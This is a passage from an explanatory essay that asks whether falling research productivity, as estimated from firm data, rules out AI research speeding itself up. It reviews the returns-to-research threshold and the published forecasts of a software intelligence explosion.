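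The industry estimates include both spillovers and business stealing, which may explain why they fell while Ando and colleagues found rising returns for firms. When one firm's gain is another's loss, research can benefit individual firms but do little for the industry. Lashkari and Pearce note that faster obsolescence or weaker spillovers would reconcile the two findings.

A change in who does research could also lower its average productivity. According to Fort and colleagues, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns to Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) shows that average productivity falls when more workers move from production into research, because people differ in how well they suit research, and that this decline is temporary.

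### What both sides accept

Few researchers dispute that the ratio of growth to research has fallen. Clancy's review finds few exceptions to the rule that constant percentage progress takes more and more research. Alston and Pardey repeated the calculation for the whole US economy with their own data and found that growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005. Fort and colleagues find the same divergence between research and growth in Census data, and Ando and colleagues agree that the 2020 paper's measure has declined.

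Critics question whether this decline is enough to show that ideas are getting harder to find. They want evidence that a researcher produces fewer or worse ideas, and the patent data provide little of it. Clancy points out that all these studies use indirect measures, because nobody knows how to count ideas. He adds that even if research has become less productive, the cause may be the institutions that support it, such as companies that have withdrawn from basic science, rather than a shortage of things left to discover.

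## What do the firm figures say about whether AI research could speed itself up?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Falling research productivity is an obvious objection, because each improvement would make AI a better researcher but also make the next improvement harder to find. Progress speeds up only if AI's research effort grows quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

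Most recent forecasts concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and progress accelerates even though the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. These forecasts use the same growth model as Bloom and colleagues.

### The threshold for acceleration

With an allowance for duplicated work, the model is

Ȧ/A = θ × A^(−β) × S^λ

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant. β sets how strongly research productivity falls as technology improves. λ sets how much the flow of ideas rises when more researchers work at the same time. λ is 1 if they never duplicate each other's work, and lower if they do. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites an earlier analysis that pooled several studies and found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input.

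When people do the research, S depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, and that A is the efficiency of the software. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so S = cA, where c is a constant that depends on the computers. Putting this into the equation gives

Ȧ/A = θc^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort, and growth accelerates when r is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles.

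Eth and Davidson's Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives an example of progress on either side of the threshold. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued indefinitely, all the doublings together would take eight months.

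Ideas get harder to find in both versions, because each doubling takes more papers than the last. Falling research productivity alone therefore does not rule out that AI research could accelerate. With λ = 1, research productivity falls whenever β is above 0, but growth slows only if β is above 1. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1−β). If β is 0.5, research productivity drops by 29%, but there are twice as many researchers, so growth is 1.41 times as fast. If β is 1.1, growth is 0.93 times as fast, and if β is 1.8, it is 0.57 times as fast.

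In this equation, A reaches infinity in a finite time if r is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such growth is harder than the equation suggests, because each round of improvement takes time. Progress could be faster than exponential for a long while, but it could not approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per round shrank rapidly towards zero. He also points out that the model describes a growing supply of AI labour, not growing intelligence.

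### From the yearly decline to r

Calculating r from the 10% yearly decline at listed firms also requires the growth rate of A. With λ = 1, research productivity falls at β times that growth rate, so β is the yearly decline divided by the yearly growth of A, and r is 1/β. The working paper by Bloom and colleagues gives β for most of their cases.

| Case | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
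|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed firms, market value | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields, one of two measures | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.1 |

Research productivity fell at similar rates for corn and for firms' market value. But market value grew by about 10% a year and corn yields by only about 1.4%, so the firms made far more progress for a similar yearly decline. Chips have the lowest β in the table even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. It fell quickly because chipmakers expanded research rapidly.

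The next table covers firms followed over three decades. Its β values come from the working paper, and its r values are calculated from the authors' rates of growth and decline.

| Idea output | β | r | r if wages grew 1% a year faster | r with λ = 0.75 | r ignoring slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Market value | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Employment | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
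| Sales per worker | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The main estimates of r range from 0.6 to 1.1, so they fall on both sides of the threshold. Small changes in method can move an estimate across it. For example, using the faster-growing wage from the online appendix raises r for sales per worker from 0.9 to 1.2.

Allowing for duplicated work lowers r instead. With a λ of 0.75, part of the fall in research productivity comes from researchers duplicating each other's work, so β is lower, but λ falls proportionally more than β.

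The last column uses a shortcut common in AI forecasting. If growth is steady and λ is 1, β equals the growth of research divided by the growth of output. For sales, this is 6.7% divided by about 10%, or 0.7, well below the 1.1 in the working paper. The shortcut's figure is lower because it includes only the added research, not the part of the decline that came from slower sales growth.

Which figure is better depends on why sales growth slowed. If ideas became harder to find, the slowdown should be counted in β, and r is about 0.9. If firms were ageing, or demand was weak after the financial crisis, 0.7 is the better figure, and r is about 1.5. The disputed cause of the decline therefore determines whether the firm figures put r above or below the threshold.

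Excluding shrinking firms also biases the estimates, because the remaining firms grew unusually fast. Dividing the decline by their high growth rate makes β look lower, and r higher, than they would be for a typical firm.

### Why firms are a poor guide to AI research

Even a precise r for firms would not show whether AI research could speed itself up, because the threshold of 1 depends on the unit used to measure A. In the AI model, doubling A doubles the research workforce. Sales have no such link to research effort, and they may not reflect ideas at all.

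Changing the unit changes r. If engineers measured software by a score that doubled once for every two doublings of efficiency, r would be half as large for the same research. In the appendix's estimates for chips, which use the same adjusted wage series, β is 0.2 for transistor density and 0.3 for productivity in the semiconductor industry, so r is 5 for density and about 3.3 for productivity.

Firms also use ideas from outside. A carmaker's sales may rise because a supplier invented a better battery, but the supplier's research does not appear in the carmaker's budget. If outside research grew faster than the firm's own, the firm's researchers get credit for too much of the growth, and r comes out too high.

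Finally, a firm's higher sales can pay for more researchers, but managers have to decide to hire them, and wages limit how many they can afford. In the AI model, by contrast, better software adds to research effort directly.

### What forecasters use instead

The forecasts discussed below cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* for its growth model, its general finding or its estimate for the whole economy. None of them takes its r for software from the Compustat figures.

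Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, quotes an economy-wide r of about 0.32 for the US. The researchers' own replication gave 0.25. They use these figures only to show that software may have higher returns than other fields.

Their best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each update improves its play. The researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold, but the true value could be above it.

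For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, their central estimates were above the threshold of 1. But in each case they had only a single average rate of progress, and they measured research effort by counting the people publishing in the field. The threshold also fits some of these cases poorly. In computer vision, for example, the data measure the computing needed to train a system, not how many copies of it a computer can run.

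Later forecasts rely heavily on the computer vision estimate of r, which was 1.4 with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised it to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's main training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because fixed hardware would limit experiments. They cite the 2020 paper to support the growth model but do not take a value of r from that paper.

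Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, sets out a longer series of adjustments:

- They double 1.4 to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training.
- They lower it to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and then to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick the easy gains that appear at each new scale of hardware.
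- They lower it to 1.2, because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%. The adjustments, several of them guesses, change r by more than the gap between the starting estimate and the threshold.

Even with the median of 1.2 and their other median assumptions, each doubling of software makes progress only about 3.5% faster. Most of the early speed-up comes from the jump in research effort when AI takes over the research. They assume this jump makes software progress eight times as fast.

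In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite the 2020 paper for the finding that in traditional industries a 1% rise in the technology level raises the flow of improvements by well under 1%. This means that β is well above zero, which leaves open whether AI research would accelerate.

They estimate the whole loop from better AI to better AI research instead of settling on one value of r for software. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of around 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it has been rising.

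Cunningham and colleagues also build on a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which hardware can grow. Better AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Progress could then accelerate even if the software loop were too weak to cause this alone.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in the standard model enough first-year computer science students could outperform a leading AI researcher. He replaces r with two numbers, both of which have to be above 1. Efficiency returns measure how quickly research increases the AI labour that a given computer supplies. Capability returns measure how quickly research shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people delay the rest, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more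 tasks.

His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22). A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. He cites the 2020 paper for the claim that new ideas are getting harder to find, and bases his estimates on data about AI.

### Missing computing power and thin data

Counting authors leaves out computing power, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. If computers did part of the work and their number was growing faster than the number of authors, the published estimates overstate people's contribution. With fixed hardware, r would then be lower.

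The firm figures partly avoid this problem, because research budgets include equipment. But at an AI company, dividing the budget by the graduate wage would understate how fast research input was growing, because the price of computing falls quickly while wages rise.

Fixed hardware would slow progress less if extra AI researchers could make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate in 2025 how far they could, using changes in the relative price of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They accept, however, that growing hardware may have driven much past progress in software.

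Estimates of software progress also vary widely. Those that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only the main training stage and others cover all improvements. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input gives r. If research input triples every year, roughly in line with their figures for staff and chips, r is 0.4 when efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, 1 when it triples and 2.1 when it grows tenfold. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

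AI companies already report that AI speeds up their own research. But each leading developer publishes different statistics, and Tadepalli notes that these may not be the most useful ones for forecasting an explosion.
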